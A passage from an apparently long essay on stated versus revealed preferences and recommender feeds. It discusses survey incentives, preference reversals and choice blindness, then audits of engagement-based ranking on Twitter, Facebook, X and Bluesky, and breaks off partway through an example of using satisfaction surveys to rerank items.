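The economists Richard Carson and Theodore Groves think much of this research addresses the wrong question. Their paper *Incentive and information properties of preference questions* (2011) distinguishes consequential questions from inconsequential ones. A question is consequential if the person believes their answer might influence a decision they care about. If they believe it can't, every answer serves them equally well, so economic theory doesn't predict what they will say. Carson and Groves therefore call experiments with purely imaginary payments "completely useless" for judging surveys that could affect policy.

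Their argument is clearest for a single yes-or-no question. Suppose a council asks residents whether to restore a river at a cost of 30 euros per household, which everyone will have to pay if the plan goes ahead. Let U₁ be the plan's utility to a resident, counting the cost, and U₀ the utility of leaving the river alone. If a yes raises the chance of restoration from p₀ to p₁, then

expected gain from saying yes instead of no = (p₁ − p₀)(U₁ − U₀)

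As long as p₁ is greater than p₀, even by one in a million, the gain is positive for residents who prefer the plan and negative for those who don't, so everyone does best by answering honestly. If p₁ equals p₀, the gain is zero whatever they say.

The result depends on the compulsory payment. If a charity asks people whether they would donate to restore the river, saying yes may encourage it to launch the appeal but doesn't commit them to donating. When the appeal comes, they can let others pay. Carson and Groves conclude that the survey will overstate the river's value and the donations will understate it, so the gap between them reflects errors in both. People have the same incentive to say yes when a company asks whether they would buy a new product, because a yes makes the company more likely to offer it and they can decide later whether to buy it. A viewer asked whether they would watch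 opera if the app offered it also has a reason to say yes, since they lose nothing by having the option.

*Truth in Consequentiality* (Vossler, Doyon and Rondeau, 2012) tested the theory with 220 volunteers in Quebec, who each voted on twelve proposals to plant rows of trees on farmland. Each proposal had a price. In one group, a die picked one of the twelve votes, and that proposal went ahead with a probability equal to its share of yes votes. If it did, everyone in the session paid its price. A separate survey group paid nothing but was told that a government agency would see the results. For a typical project, the estimated average value was 45.05 Canadian dollars in the paying group and 59.63 in the survey group, or 32 per cent more.

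The difference was no longer detectable when the researchers kept only those members of the survey group who thought their answers had more than a weak chance of influencing policy. But the survey group had only 55 members to begin with, so this subset may have been too small to reveal a real difference. The statistical model also implies that the amount people would pay for each extra metre of trees fell gradually as their perceived influence rose, from about 12 cents at a rating of 1 on a six-point scale to about 3 cents at a rating of 5. The figure with real payments was about 4 cents. The researchers did not assign these beliefs at random, so people who expected to have influence may have differed in other ways, such as taking more care over the survey.

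The results of a field experiment on voting for a public good also fit the theory (Carson, Groves and List, 2013, *Consequentiality*). *Understanding hypothetical bias* (Penn and Hu, 2018) reviewed 131 studies and found less bias when researchers made answers consequential, asked people how certain they were, or used "cheap talk", which warns people that others tend to overstate. Carson and Groves distrust cheap talk. They argue that any warning that lowers the answers will seem to work, even if it does so by making people suspect that the product is bad.

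Consequences can also give people reasons to exaggerate. Suppose nine viewers have given a film an average of 3 stars and a tenth thinks it deserves 4. An honest rating raises the average to 3.1, but a rating of 5 raises it to 3.2, so a viewer who wants the public score to be closer to 4 has a reason to give 5. If ratings affect only the viewer's own feed, the viewer has less to gain by misleading the system, but may still mark a harmless video "not interested" to try to get rid of the whole genre. If ratings never seem to change anything, people will learn that the question is inconsequential.

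### When the method of asking changes the ranking

Hypothetical bias at least presupposes that people have a price in mind and report it badly. The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic found a problem that goes deeper. In *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971) offered people pairs of bets such as this one:

| Bet | Chance of winning | Chance of losing | Expected value |
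|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 99% chance of $4 | 1% chance of losing $1 | $3.95 |
| Long shot | 33% chance of $16 | 67% chance of losing $2 | $3.94 |

In the first experiment, 173 male students saw pairs of bets, each with a safe bet and a long shot, and chose which bet in each pair they would rather play. About an hour later they saw the bets one at a time and named the lowest price they would sell each for. If both answers came from a single ranking, the bet a student chose should also have had the higher price. But 127 of the students (73 per cent) put a higher price on the long shot in every pair where they had chosen the safe bet. Economists call this preference reversal.

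Lichtenstein and Slovic attribute the reversals to how people work out their answers. To set a price, people start with the amount they could win and adjust it downwards for the odds and the possible loss, usually by too little. Starting from $16 therefore leads to a higher price than starting from $4. A choice between two bets has no such starting point, so the amount they could win matters less. The explanation also fits the finding that reversals were rarer when students named the most they would pay for a bet rather than a selling price, since buyers tend to name lower amounts.

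The effect persisted when real money was at stake. In a further experiment, 14 students played the bets and kept their winnings. Beforehand, they received long instructions on why honest prices were in their interest and had several chances to revise their answers. They still put a higher price on the long shot in 56 per cent of the cases where they had chosen the safe bet. They made the opposite reversal in only 11 per cent of the cases where they had chosen the long shot. If carelessness were the only cause, the two rates should have been closer.

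Noise plays some part in these reversals. Alós–Ferrer, Granić and colleagues (2015), in *Preference Reversals*, replicated the pattern and found that people took longer over choices they later contradicted, which suggests they had found the bets hard to rank. The paper attributes reversals to imprecise preferences combined with a tendency to overprice long shots.

The designers of a film app also have to decide whether to ask viewers to score films or to choose between them. A viewer might give a film about the Second World War five stars and a comedy four, and still pick the comedy when the app shows both. The viewer may be scoring each film against an idea of what a great film is, whereas choosing means comparing the two films with each other. Even honest answers wouldn't show which ranking is the true one, so the designers have to judge which question is closer to the decision the app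 will make for the viewer.

### Wanting, forecasting and explaining

People use similar words to make different kinds of claims about themselves, and they can be right about one kind and wrong about the others. "I want fewer feud videos" reports a preference. "I would enjoy a documentary on Friday" is a forecast that we can check on Friday. "I watched because I was bored" is a claim about a cause, and to test it we would need to know what the person would have done if they had not been bored.

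People make systematic errors when they predict what they will want. In an experiment published in 1990 by the marketing scholar Itamar Simonson, students chose snacks to eat at three weekly classes. Of the students who chose all three in advance, 64 per cent picked three different snacks, compared with 9 per cent of those who chose each week's snack on the day. The students who planned ahead seem to have overestimated how soon they would tire of their favourite. Someone who fills in a form about next month's viewing may likewise ask for more variety than they will want, even if they don't aspire to be a better person.

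People find it even harder to explain their preferences than to state them. Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977) that people often have no direct access to the causes of their behaviour. In their best-known demonstration, shoppers judged which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best. The pair on the far right was chosen by 40 per cent, and the pair on the far left by 12 per cent. When asked why, shoppers cited qualities such as the knit or weave. Nobody mentioned position, and nearly all denied that it could have mattered. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their own behaviour much as an outsider would, by picking a plausible reason.

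Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller objected in 1978 that the test was unfair. Each shopper saw the stockings in only one arrangement, so no shopper could have noticed an effect that appears only when a researcher compares dozens of people. The shoppers may also have looked from left to right and liked the last pair best, which would make position only part of the explanation. Nisbett and Wilson accepted that people usually know more than outsiders about their own feelings, plans and focus of attention. Their argument is about people's explanations, so it does not show that a person who asks for fewer feud videos is wrong about wanting fewer.

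In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues tested how people explain their choices. They showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which was more attractive. The experimenter then handed over the chosen photograph and asked for the reasons. In three of the fifteen trials, the experimenter used a conjuring trick with a hidden card to hand over the rejected photograph instead. Participants noticed at the time in only 13 per cent of these trials, and in no more than 26 per cent when the count included people who said later that something had seemed wrong. In the rest, they explained a choice they had not made, sometimes by pointing to features that only the rejected face had. One man said he liked earrings, although the woman he had chosen wore none. The researchers call this choice blindness.

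The effect has appeared outside the laboratory. In 2010 Hall, Johansson and colleagues ran a tasting stall in a supermarket, where 180 shoppers chose between two jams or two teas and then were asked to sample their choice again. The jars had a secret second compartment, which let the researchers swap in the option the shopper had rejected. The shoppers detected no more than a third of the swaps. Even when the jams were as different as cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit, they missed about half.

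These experiments are limited evidence about how people explain everyday choices. The participants had little at stake, and many may have had only a slight preference. Someone who gives a false explanation after being tricked might still give a true one otherwise. Claire Petitmengin and colleagues repeated the photograph experiment in 2013, but for some choices an interviewer first helped participants describe in detail how they had decided. Participants then detected 80 per cent of the swaps in those choices. People can evidently recall more about a decision than they usually do, but few apps could provide a trained interviewer to help users do this for every video.

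Choice blindness also affects what people later prefer. In a later experiment by Johansson and colleagues, participants who had accepted a swapped photograph saw the same pair again and were more likely than before to pick the face they had originally rejected. Labelling a recommendation "because you love celebrity news" could have a similar effect, though the experiment did not test feeds.

Errors in people's explanations matter to engineers who use survey answers to learn what behaviour means. In the earlier example, 40 per cent of viewers who were checking a claim searched for it afterwards, against 5 per cent of those watching for enjoyment. Suppose the engineers ask viewers for their motives, and a fifth of those who give each answer actually had the other motive. Among those who say they were checking, 0.8 × 40 + 0.2 × 5 = 33 per cent search. Among those who say they were watching for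 enjoyment, 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 40 = 12 per cent do. The engineers would conclude that a search multiplies the odds that a viewer was checking by 33/12 = 2.75, when the right figure is 40/5 = 8.

### Who rates, and what the stars mean

Most people who use a recommender rarely rate anything, and many never touch the controls. Those who do are not a random sample. Suppose 1,000 people watch a video, of whom 50 love it, 50 hate it and 900 think it is fine. If 40 per cent of those who love it, 20 per cent of those who hate it and 2 per cent of the rest rate it, the app gets 48 ratings. Twenty of those, or 42 per cent, come from people who love the video, who are only 5 per cent of the audience.

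Benjamin Marlin and colleagues measured this kind of distortion on Yahoo's online radio service in 2007. They asked 5,400 users to rate ten randomly chosen songs and compared those ratings with ratings of songs users had picked themselves. The random songs got far more low ratings. People mostly choose to hear and rate music they expect to like, so a model that learns only from voluntary ratings will overestimate how much they would like everything else. Engineers can correct for this as they correct for position, by giving more weight to the kinds of ratings people rarely leave, but they need ratings of some randomly chosen songs to estimate those weights.

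When a system shows users its predicted rating before they rate an item, their ratings also partly reflect that prediction. Dan Cosley and colleagues reported in 2003 that when users of the film site MovieLens rated films again, their scores moved towards the prediction on the screen, even when the researchers had deliberately made it a star too high or too low.

Even an accurate rating may not give the system the information it needs. In 2017 Todd Yellin, then a vice president at Netflix, told reporters that members would give documentaries five stars and silly films three, but watch the silly films more. Netflix replaced the stars with thumbs up and down, which in its tests brought in three times as many ratings. The members could have been rating sincerely rather than showing off, since someone can believe that a documentary is the better film and still prefer to watch the silly one tonight.

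People's answers are more likely to reflect their aspirations when an app asks about the future. A new user may tick "science" and "history" on a list of topics because they hope to become someone who watches them. Few people would think to ask for videos of strangers pressure-washing their driveways, though they may watch one every night. If the app treats the ticked topics as a complete list, it will leave out ordinary pleasures that the person doesn't want to give up. The ticks may reflect what the person would choose on deliberation, but an unticked box is weak evidence that they don't want something, since they may never have considered it.

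Topic labels can also be too broad to show what people mean. Someone who ticks "football" may follow one club and not care about the rest of the league. Refusals are just as easy to misread, because the available answers may not include the person's actual reason. In 2018 the journalist Gillian Brockell, whose son was stillborn, published an open letter to technology companies about the advertisements for baby products that followed her online. She wrote that when grieving parents click "I don't want to see this ad" and give the reason "It's not relevant to me", the system responds as if the baby has been born and shows them advertisements for nursing bras.

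### What people can tell a system that clicks cannot

Stated preferences can still be useful evidence despite these problems. Carson and Groves point out that polls taken shortly before an election predict votes well on average. Murphy and colleagues cite an earlier comparison in which survey estimates of the value of goods such as parks correlated at 0.89 with estimates based on behaviour. Both kinds of survey ask about fairly definite options. Stated preferences are weakest as evidence when the question is vague, concerns the distant future or asks the person to explain a cause.

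Some information also reaches the system only if the person provides it. A man who has stopped gambling may have years of clicks on betting tips. He can scroll past betting videos for weeks, but the system may treat this as boredom with those particular videos and try others. If he says "never show me gambling", he rules out all gambling videos, including ones the system has not yet tried. He may still click on one if it appears. A model trained on clicks would then count his refusal as a mistake, even though he refused because he expected to click.

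A log of past behaviour can miss a person's goals. Someone who has just decided to learn Portuguese has no record of watching Portuguese lessons. A recommender might discover the interest by chance, but only by showing a lesson to someone whose history gives no reason to. If the app accepts written requests, the person can state the goal directly. The request does not show that they will keep up the lessons, and a system that counts every unwatched lesson as a rejection may stop recommending them after a bad week.

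People can also say when their preferences change. The person who read about a friend's illness for two weeks can say that the results were good and the posts can stop, so the system doesn't have to learn this slowly from the posts they ignore. But a stated preference can also go out of date. If the person had muted all posts about the illness during the tests because the posts were frightening, the mute might still be in force a year later, when the friend is well and the person has forgotten setting it.

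## How the two kinds of evidence compare on real feeds

In early 2023, Twitter users could switch between a home page that ranked posts by predicted engagement and one that listed the newest posts from the accounts they followed. Between 11 and 27 February, Milli and colleagues used the two versions to test whether people say they want the posts that engagement-based ranking picks for them.

### Two timelines and a questionnaire

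The researchers recruited 806 American users, who each installed a browser extension. The extension copied the top ten posts from each user's engagement-based timeline while hiding the page from view. At the same time, the researchers downloaded the ten newest posts from accounts the user followed. On average, the two lists shared 2.35 posts. Users then answered questions about every post, with the two lists mixed in random order. Some users took part up to four times, for a total of 1,730 completed surveys.

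Users said how angry, sad, anxious and happy the author of each post seemed, and how the post made them feel. For political posts, they also said which way the post leaned and whether it was hostile to people on the other side. Their stated preference was their answer of yes, no or indifferent when asked whether they wanted to see posts like this one on Twitter.

The chronological list is a baseline because people choose whom to follow. Someone who follows angry accounts will see angry posts on both lists, so any extra anger on the engagement-based list must come from Twitter's selection. Twitter's experiments had shown that people spend more time on the platform with the engagement-based timeline. If time spent and survey answers reflected the same ranking of posts, users should also have said they wanted that timeline's posts more.

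The table gives the difference between the engagement-based and chronological timelines. The unit is the standard deviation, which here measures how widely users' averages varied in the chronological timeline.

| Measure | All posts | Political posts |
|---|---|---|
| Anger the author expressed | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger the reader felt | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Whether the reader wanted posts like this | +0.06 | −0.18 |

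The ranking made posts much angrier but hardly more wanted. If users' averages follow a bell curve, the rise in anger of 0.47 standard deviations takes someone from the middle of the group to above about 68 per cent of it, while the rise of 0.06 in how much users wanted the posts takes them above only 52 per cent. Users wanted the ranking's political posts less than those in the chronological timeline. The ranking's posts were also more partisan and more hostile to the other side, by 0.24 in each case, and readers felt worse about the other side after reading them.

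Milli and colleagues predicted that the engagement-based timeline would make readers happier and less angry, because platforms keep the rankings that bring people back. Readers reported slightly more happiness, but also more anger, sadness and anxiety.

The audit did not record what these users did with the posts, so its evidence about their behaviour is indirect. They may have engaged with political posts on impulse, as in the two-selves model, or they may have acted deliberately and Twitter misinterpreted why. Twitter's formula weighted replies much more heavily than likes, so a user who replied to tell an opponent they were wrong could be shown more posts from opponents. The users' answers could also mislead. Someone who wants two political posts a day may engage with them deliberately and still say truthfully, after reading six, that they don't want to see more like these.

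The participants were younger than Twitter users in a 2020 national survey and more often Democrats (56 per cent, against 43 per cent in the survey). The audit also captured only single moments, but over time the ranking changes the chronological baseline too, because it influences whom people follow and what authors write. The ranking also may not have been based on engagement alone. On the fourth day of the study, the newsletter Platformer reported that Twitter had built a special system to show people Elon Musk's posts first, which Musk denied.

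### What ranking by answers removed

The researchers then used the answers to build a third timeline for each user. A post scored 1 for a yes, 0 for indifference and −1 for a no. The ten posts with the highest scores made up the new timeline, with ties broken at random.

The timeline ranked by stated preferences contained less anger, sadness and anxiety, more happiness, and fewer partisan or hostile posts than the engagement-based timeline. But the drop in hostility came almost entirely from removing posts by the other political side. Posts attacking the reader's own side became rarer, while the share attacking the other side stayed about the same.

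Suppose a Democrat's engagement-based timeline contains two posts by Democrats attacking Republicans, two by Republicans attacking Democrats, and six about football. Asked which posts she wants to see, she rejects the two by Republicans and accepts the rest. If two more football posts replace the ones she rejected, the number of hostile posts falls from four to two. The timeline is calmer for her, but both remaining hostile posts attack Republicans, and she no longer sees any posts by Republicans.

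The new timeline also did not detectably change how readers felt about either side, compared with the engagement-based one. So the audit gives no reason to think that ranking by readers' answers would make them less hostile to their opponents. People can want to hear their opponents criticised even on reflection.

Because users had only three possible answers, many posts tied, and Milli and colleagues tried breaking ties in favour of posts without hostility to the other side. This greatly reduced hostile content without giving users more posts from their own side. However, the tie-break added a judgement about hostility that the users had not made.

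The pool was also small. The third timeline kept ten posts from a pool of at most about twenty, and engagement-based ranking had picked roughly half of that pool. Users might have welcomed polite posts from the other side if there had been more to choose from, and a platform could look for such posts among millions.

### Friends' posts on Facebook

In *Automating Automaticity*, Agan, Davenport and colleagues (2023) asked whether Facebook's News Feed favoured posts by friends of the user's own race. Interviewers met 662 American users on Zoom and went through the first 60 posts in each person's feed while the user shared their screen. Users rated each post by a friend from 1 (could skip it) to 7 (definitely wanted to see it), and the interviewer noted the friend's apparent race.

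On average, users wanted to see posts by friends of their own race about as much as posts by other friends. But among posts that users rated equally, News Feed ranked those by friends of their own race 1.19 places higher. In India, where the researchers interviewed 200 users and compared Hindus with Muslims, the gap was 1.11 places.

For 104 of the American users, the researchers also recorded the ten posts that the person had most recently reacted to or commented on.

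| Ten posts per user | Share by friends of the user's own race |
|---|---|
| Posts the user most wanted to see | 44.7% |
| First posts in News Feed | 50.5% |
| Posts the user had last reacted to or commented on | 59.9% |

Users interacted with friends of their own race more than their ratings suggested, and the figure for News Feed lies between the two. Agan and colleagues think the error is in the behaviour. People scroll quickly, and snap decisions tend to be more biased than considered ones, so a system that learns from scrolling will pick up biases that users don't endorse.

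In one experiment, 981 people chose films recommended by strangers. The researchers randomly assigned the strangers names that suggested a race and gender. With plenty of time, people were 1.4 percentage points more likely to choose a film if the recommender's name suggested someone like them. When a fast countdown rushed them, they were 3.1 points more likely to do so. A ranking model trained on the rushed choices placed such films 2.7 places higher, while a model trained on the unhurried choices placed them about one place higher.

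A second experiment with 753 white men gives weaker support. Neither the rushed nor the unhurried group clearly favoured recommenders like themselves. The models trained on their choices still favoured such recommenders, by 3.3 places for the rushed group and 1.9 for the unhurried group. Ranking can magnify small differences in this way, because it puts a film with a predicted 18 per cent chance of being chosen above one with 17 per cent, just as it would if the figures were 90 and 10.

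The researchers also examined Facebook's People You May Know, which suggests new friends. Users report deciding more carefully there, and in the United States the researchers detected no preference for the user's own race. This fits their explanation, but the two algorithms differ in many other ways. The ratings also differ, because users rated how familiar each suggested person was rather than how much they wanted to see a post.

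The Facebook ratings may be too generous. Few people would want to tell an interviewer that they would rather skip their Black friends' posts. Agan and colleagues reply that participants did not know the study was about race, and that hiding a bias would require keeping a running tally over 60 posts. But someone could hide a bias without a tally by rating each post by a friend of another race a little higher. If that happened, part of the gap reflects inaccurate ratings. News Feed may also have favoured close friends, who are often of the same race. The result held when the researchers excluded family members, but that does not rule out an effect from other close ties.

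### Why the audits point in opposite directions

On Twitter, ranking posts by users' stated preferences would have shown people more posts from their own political side than ranking by behaviour. On Facebook, it would have shown them fewer posts from their own racial or religious group. Milli and colleagues suggest that favouring one's political side may be partly deliberate, whereas favouring one's race may be mostly automatic. Someone may be dismayed to learn they have been scrolling past posts by friends of another race, yet happy to avoid posts by the other party.

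People may also be more willing to admit to one preference than to the other. If, on reflection, they wanted to see less of both groups, they might say so about political opponents but keep quiet about race. The audits would then produce opposite results even though the preferences were alike. To test this, researchers would have to compare answers given to an interviewer with answers given in private, which neither audit did.

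The posts also differed. The Facebook users rated posts by people they had accepted as friends, and many of those posts were presumably about holidays and birthdays. A political post on Twitter may come from a stranger and insult the reader. Someone who rejects it may be objecting to the insult, so the rejection is weak evidence that they would also reject a civil post from the same side.

The platforms may also have learned from different kinds of behaviour. People like and comment on posts by friends who resemble them, so learning from those actions favours the user's own group. On Twitter, people also reply to opponents to argue. If Twitter counts these replies as interest, its ranking will show more posts from the other side, and ranking by users' stated preferences will remove them. This explanation doesn't require people's reflective preferences about race and politics to differ.

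We cannot choose between these explanations from the two audits alone, because they differ in group, question, platform and kind of post. A better test would ask the same people the same question about political, racial and religious groups on one platform.

### Likes, replies and values on X

Twitter became X in July 2023 and has since replaced the ranking system that Milli and colleagues audited. The new system gives replies a lower basic weight. Facebook now shows more recommended posts from accounts that users don't follow, so a finding about friends' posts covers less of what people see there.

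The study of 715 X users mentioned earlier offers a newer comparison, with data from September and October 2024. In *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) used a questionnaire to rank each user's values, then measured how closely that order matched the values expressed in different sets of posts. A correlation of 1 would mean the same order and −1 the reverse.

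Posts from the accounts people followed matched their values fairly well (0.30). Among those posts, the For You feed favoured ones that conflicted slightly with the user's values (−0.15). The figures differed by party and kind of action.

| Posts compared with the user's values | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Posts the user liked | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Posts the user reposted | 0.41 | 0.28 |
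| Posts the user replied to | −0.07 | 0.06 |
| Posts the feed favoured | −0.23 | −0.04 |

Three kinds of behaviour, following, liking and reposting, agreed with what people said they valued, and only replying did not. The figures for likes and reposts do not seem to support Stanford HAI's summary of the study, which was that people engage more with content they disagree with. The problem therefore seems to be treating a reply as a stronger sign of interest than a like, more than relying on behaviour in general.

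This is a plausible interpretation of the 2023 audit as well, but Epstein and colleagues did not test it by changing the weights. Their data on users' own likes, reposts and replies include only 961 actions by 149 people. When they repeated the study, the feed still conflicted with Democrats' values (−0.20) but very slightly matched Republicans' values (0.04). A questionnaire about values also does not measure what people want to read, since someone who cares deeply about protecting nature may use X to read about football.

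In a related experiment, people chose which values they wanted to see in their feeds. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) reports that ranking posts by those values produced an order uncorrelated with the engagement-based order, and concludes that current rankings do not reflect the values users want to see. The finding is weaker than it may sound, because a ranking based only on values ignores a post's subject, author and recency, all of which can make someone want to see it. Two rankings can therefore be uncorrelated because they measure different things, even if each captures part of what the user wants.

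### Chosen topics in a news app

News readers also state preferences when they tell an app which topics interest them. In the news app Park studied, 698 users had both a profile and clicks that could be matched to articles. Park compared the categories each person selected with the three they clicked most.

For 77.22 per cent of users, the category they clicked most was among their stated interests. When Park shuffled the profiles so that each person's clicks were compared with somebody else's interests, the figure was still 61.54 per cent. With random sets of interests, the same size as the real ones and weighted by each category's popularity, it was 54.81 per cent. Chance agreement is this high because a single category accounts for 69 per cent of readers' clicks, so an app could guess many people's favourite topic without asking them.

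Park also measured how much the two whole lists overlapped by dividing the number of categories on both by the number on at least one. Suppose someone selects politics, sport, culture and science, but mostly clicks on politics, crime and weather. One category is on both lists and six are on at least one, so the overlap is 1/6, or about 0.17. The average overlap in the study was 0.23, compared with 0.16 for shuffled profiles and 0.14 for random ones.

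This low figure exaggerates the conflict between stated interests and clicks. A person who selects six categories and clicks only on three of them scores 0.5, although nothing they clicked contradicts what they said. Many users had also clicked very little. Among those with at least five clicks, the average overlap was 0.30.

Some of the remaining gap between the clicks and the profile needn't be an error in either. Someone with no interest in weather news will still open a storm warning for their own town. About 65 per cent of clicks came through headline sections, and those clicks tended to fit the reader's stated interests less well than clicks made on a category page. People looking at headlines react to what is there rather than choosing a topic first, as they do when they open a category page.

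The data include only one undated copy of each profile. A user who noticed they were reading a lot of crime news may have added crime to their interests afterwards, which would make the profile look like a better forecast than it was. Because nobody changed the recommendations at random, the study cannot show whether following the profiles more closely would have pleased readers.

### Feeds designed for someone else

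In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026) asked Americans aged 18 to 24 to design a feed. Participants first spent one minute with a mock feed of eight real Facebook posts, reacting as they normally would. They then divided ten coins among eight different posts of the same types, giving more coins to the kinds they wanted in an ideal feed.

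Participants gave far more coins to reliable sources but did not engage with them more. The researchers counted a participant as having a gap if that person engaged with a low-quality type of post that they had given one coin or none, and 34 of the 38 eligible people did. But with ten coins to divide among eight posts, a person with no preference might give one coin to six posts and two to the others, so a single click on a poor source could count as a gap. The researchers had also told participants to respond instinctively to the mock feed while a timer ran, which probably widened the difference.

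They then interviewed only people with a gap, and the final analysis included 20 interviews. Each participant picked one of three imaginary users, such as a young conservative or a liberal activist, and ranked posts from a pool of 15 for that person. The researchers compared these rankings with a feed that ranked the same posts by their engagement on Facebook.

The participants' feeds resembled the engagement ranking less than random orderings did, and their top posts came from more reliable sources. The feeds also had about as wide a political mix. One participant placed Fox News beside CNN so that the imaginary reader would get more than one kind of content. Kim and colleagues conclude that ranking by stated preferences need not produce echo chambers, which seems to contradict the result for the third timeline on Twitter.

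The two results are still compatible, because the Twitter users said what they wanted to see themselves, while these participants decided what another person ought to see. People may recommend a balanced feed to someone else without wanting one themselves. Kim and colleagues used imaginary users partly to stop participants from trying to look good, but as a result the feeds are evidence of what participants think others should see. The pool contained a deliberate mix of political sources, so even the engagement ranking was fairly balanced.

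Four of the 20 participants produced feeds much like the engagement ranking. Two did so deliberately because they imagined working for a company that wanted to keep people on the site. The other two wanted trustworthy posts but did not know which sources were reliable. Their stated preference was clear, but they had difficulty turning it into a ranking. Every participant in the study had a gap, so it cannot show how common such gaps are. It also cannot show whether people would have stayed with the feeds they designed, because no one used them.

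### Experiments that change the feed

*The political effects of X’s feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports a 2023 experiment that randomly assigned active American users to either the algorithmic or the chronological feed for seven weeks. Moving from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one increased engagement, as Twitter's earlier experiments had found, and also shifted people's political opinions in a more conservative direction. If a feed can change opinions, later survey answers about political posts may partly reflect what the feed has been showing. Surveys therefore do not avoid the problem that a recommender may be shaping the tastes it measures.

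In another experiment, George Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues tested the effect of hiding unpleasant content. In the summer of 2022, before Musk bought Twitter, they recruited 742 users of Facebook, Twitter and YouTube and gave them a browser extension. For a random group, the extension hid any post or comment that a model predicted at least two in ten people would find rude or disrespectful, as one of the researchers explains in ProMarket. Over six weeks, this group spent about 9 per cent less time on Facebook each day. An index of engagement across the three platforms, which included time, reactions and advertisement clicks, fell by 0.054 standard deviations.

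The simplest revealed-preference interpretation is that people like toxic posts and the extension made the platforms worse for them. But hiding posts also leaves less to read, and a comment thread may make little sense when half the argument is missing. The users also spent more time on other social media, such as Reddit, so some may just have been looking for something to read.

To separate engagement from benefit, the researchers ran a second experiment with 4,120 people. Those who saw more toxic posts were 18 per cent more likely to open the comments. The researchers also asked how much people would want to be paid for a later task that involved reading similar posts. If toxic posts were simply more enjoyable, people should have accepted less, but the results were mixed, and some toxic posts left people worse off by this measure. Opening the comments shows curiosity about what they contain,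 and someone can be curious about a quarrel without wanting a feed full of quarrels. The experiment does not show how less toxicity would affect a whole platform, since the extension changed only what each participant saw.

A larger experiment on Bluesky, a social network that lets outsiders build their own feeds, tested a gentler change. Northwestern University described it in May 2026 in *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment*. William Brady and colleagues randomly assigned 2,000 American users to one of three feeds for the eight weeks around the 2024 presidential election. One ranked posts by predicted engagement and another showed them chronologically. The third demoted toxic posts and posts from people who post constantly, and promoted posts likely to start a constructive conversation.

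The engagement-based feed increased moral outrage and political content by about 37 per cent before the election and nearly 80 per cent after it, compared with the chronological feed. But it did not significantly change how much people posted, liked or shared compared with the other two feeds. After the election, people with the third feed said they enjoyed Bluesky more than those with the engagement-based feed, a difference that was not clear from their posts, likes and shares.

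This differs from the toxic-content experiment, where engagement fell. The difference may be because the extension hid posts altogether, while the third Bluesky feed changed the ranking and could show other posts instead. Milli and colleagues cite an experiment by Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues that fits this explanation. In that experiment, moving hostile political posts lower on Twitter did not reduce how much people liked and shared. But the platforms and the measures of engagement also differed, so the explanation is still a guess.

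The Bluesky experiment is good evidence that a feed can be less hostile without spoiling people's enjoyment, at least over two months on a platform whose users lean left. The researchers decided in advance what to promote and did not ask users which posts they wanted, so the experiment did not test ranking by stated preference. The third feed also combined several changes, so we cannot tell which one people liked.

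People can favour one recommender when asked about enjoyment and another when asked whether their time was well spent. *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* compared recommendations based on what people actually wanted with recommendations based on what they ideally wanted. People were more likely to choose the first kind and enjoyed it more. But they felt their time was better spent with the second kind, and were more willing to pay for that service and use it again.

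## Using survey answers to interpret behaviour

An app can ask a few people about a few videos and use their answers to interpret everyone else's clicks and viewing times, since it can't ask people about every video they watch.

### The inversion problem

Working back from behaviour to the mental state that produced it is an inversion problem. *The Inversion Problem* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2023) borrows the term from the natural sciences and explains it with sonar. A submarine commander can't see outside and knows only how long each pulse of sound takes to come back. Sound travels through sea water at roughly 1,500 metres per second, so an echo after two seconds comes from something about 1,500 metres away, because the sound has to go there and back. But the speed depends on the water's temperature, pressure and salinity. If it is 1,450 metres per second, the object is 50 metres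 closer. The commander could time a thousand more two-second echoes without learning the speed, which has to come from physics.

This mistake is easier to make with behaviour, because a click seems to have an obvious meaning. In baseball, we can compare behaviour with a written rule. The rule book defines the strike zone as a rectangle, but the pitches that umpires call strikes form a shorter, wider oval. A model trained on the umpires' calls would learn the oval, and more calls would only make its oval more exact. Similarly, more clicks help a model predict clicks. Lerman adds that quick, emotional reactions are easier to predict than considered ones because they are more frequent and vary less between people. A system that engineers judge by its predictions may therefore learn these reactions best.

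Balancing several kinds of engagement doesn't solve the problem either, because a feed that weighs likes against replies and viewing time still has no measure of satisfaction. If two videos get the same rates of every logged action but only one satisfies its viewers, any formula based on those rates gives them the same score.

Having several signals is still useful, because some actions are more automatic than others. If a headline gets many clicks but few people finish the article, the clicks were probably careless. Engineers could give more weight to the slower actions, but Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues point out that this reduces the bias without removing it. Suppose people favour friends of their own group by six percentage points when they click and by four when they comment. We can't tell from these figures whether the gap would be two points or zero if people thought carefully,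 since nobody has logged behaviour that deliberate. To estimate that gap, we need a psychological model or other evidence.

### From a small survey to a ranking

If survey answers are accurate enough, they can help us work out how clicks relate to what people prefer. Similarly, someone who knows how far away an object is can time an echo from it to work out the speed of sound.

The app picks some viewings at random and asks whether the viewer was satisfied. Engineers train a model to predict the answer from information the system has about every viewing, such as the kind of item, the viewer's history and what the viewer did. The model can then estimate an answer for people who never saw the survey. When the system ranks new items that nobody has watched yet, it uses predicted clicks and viewing times instead of real ones. It can rank by predicted satisfaction alone or add the prediction to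 its existing score.

A small survey sample can be enough because the model groups similar cases. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues imagine a "smart pantry" that orders food based on what its owner eats. If a survey finds that 50-year-olds regret eating more than a handful of Doritos a week, while 18-year-old athletes mind much less, the pantry can use these findings to order for owners who never took the survey. This assumes that people who look alike in the data would give similar answers, and that the pattern will last.

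Here is how the method could change the order of two items:

| | Celebrity item | Local news item |
|---|---|---|
| Viewers who click | 12% | 6% |
| Clickers who are satisfied | 30% | 80% |
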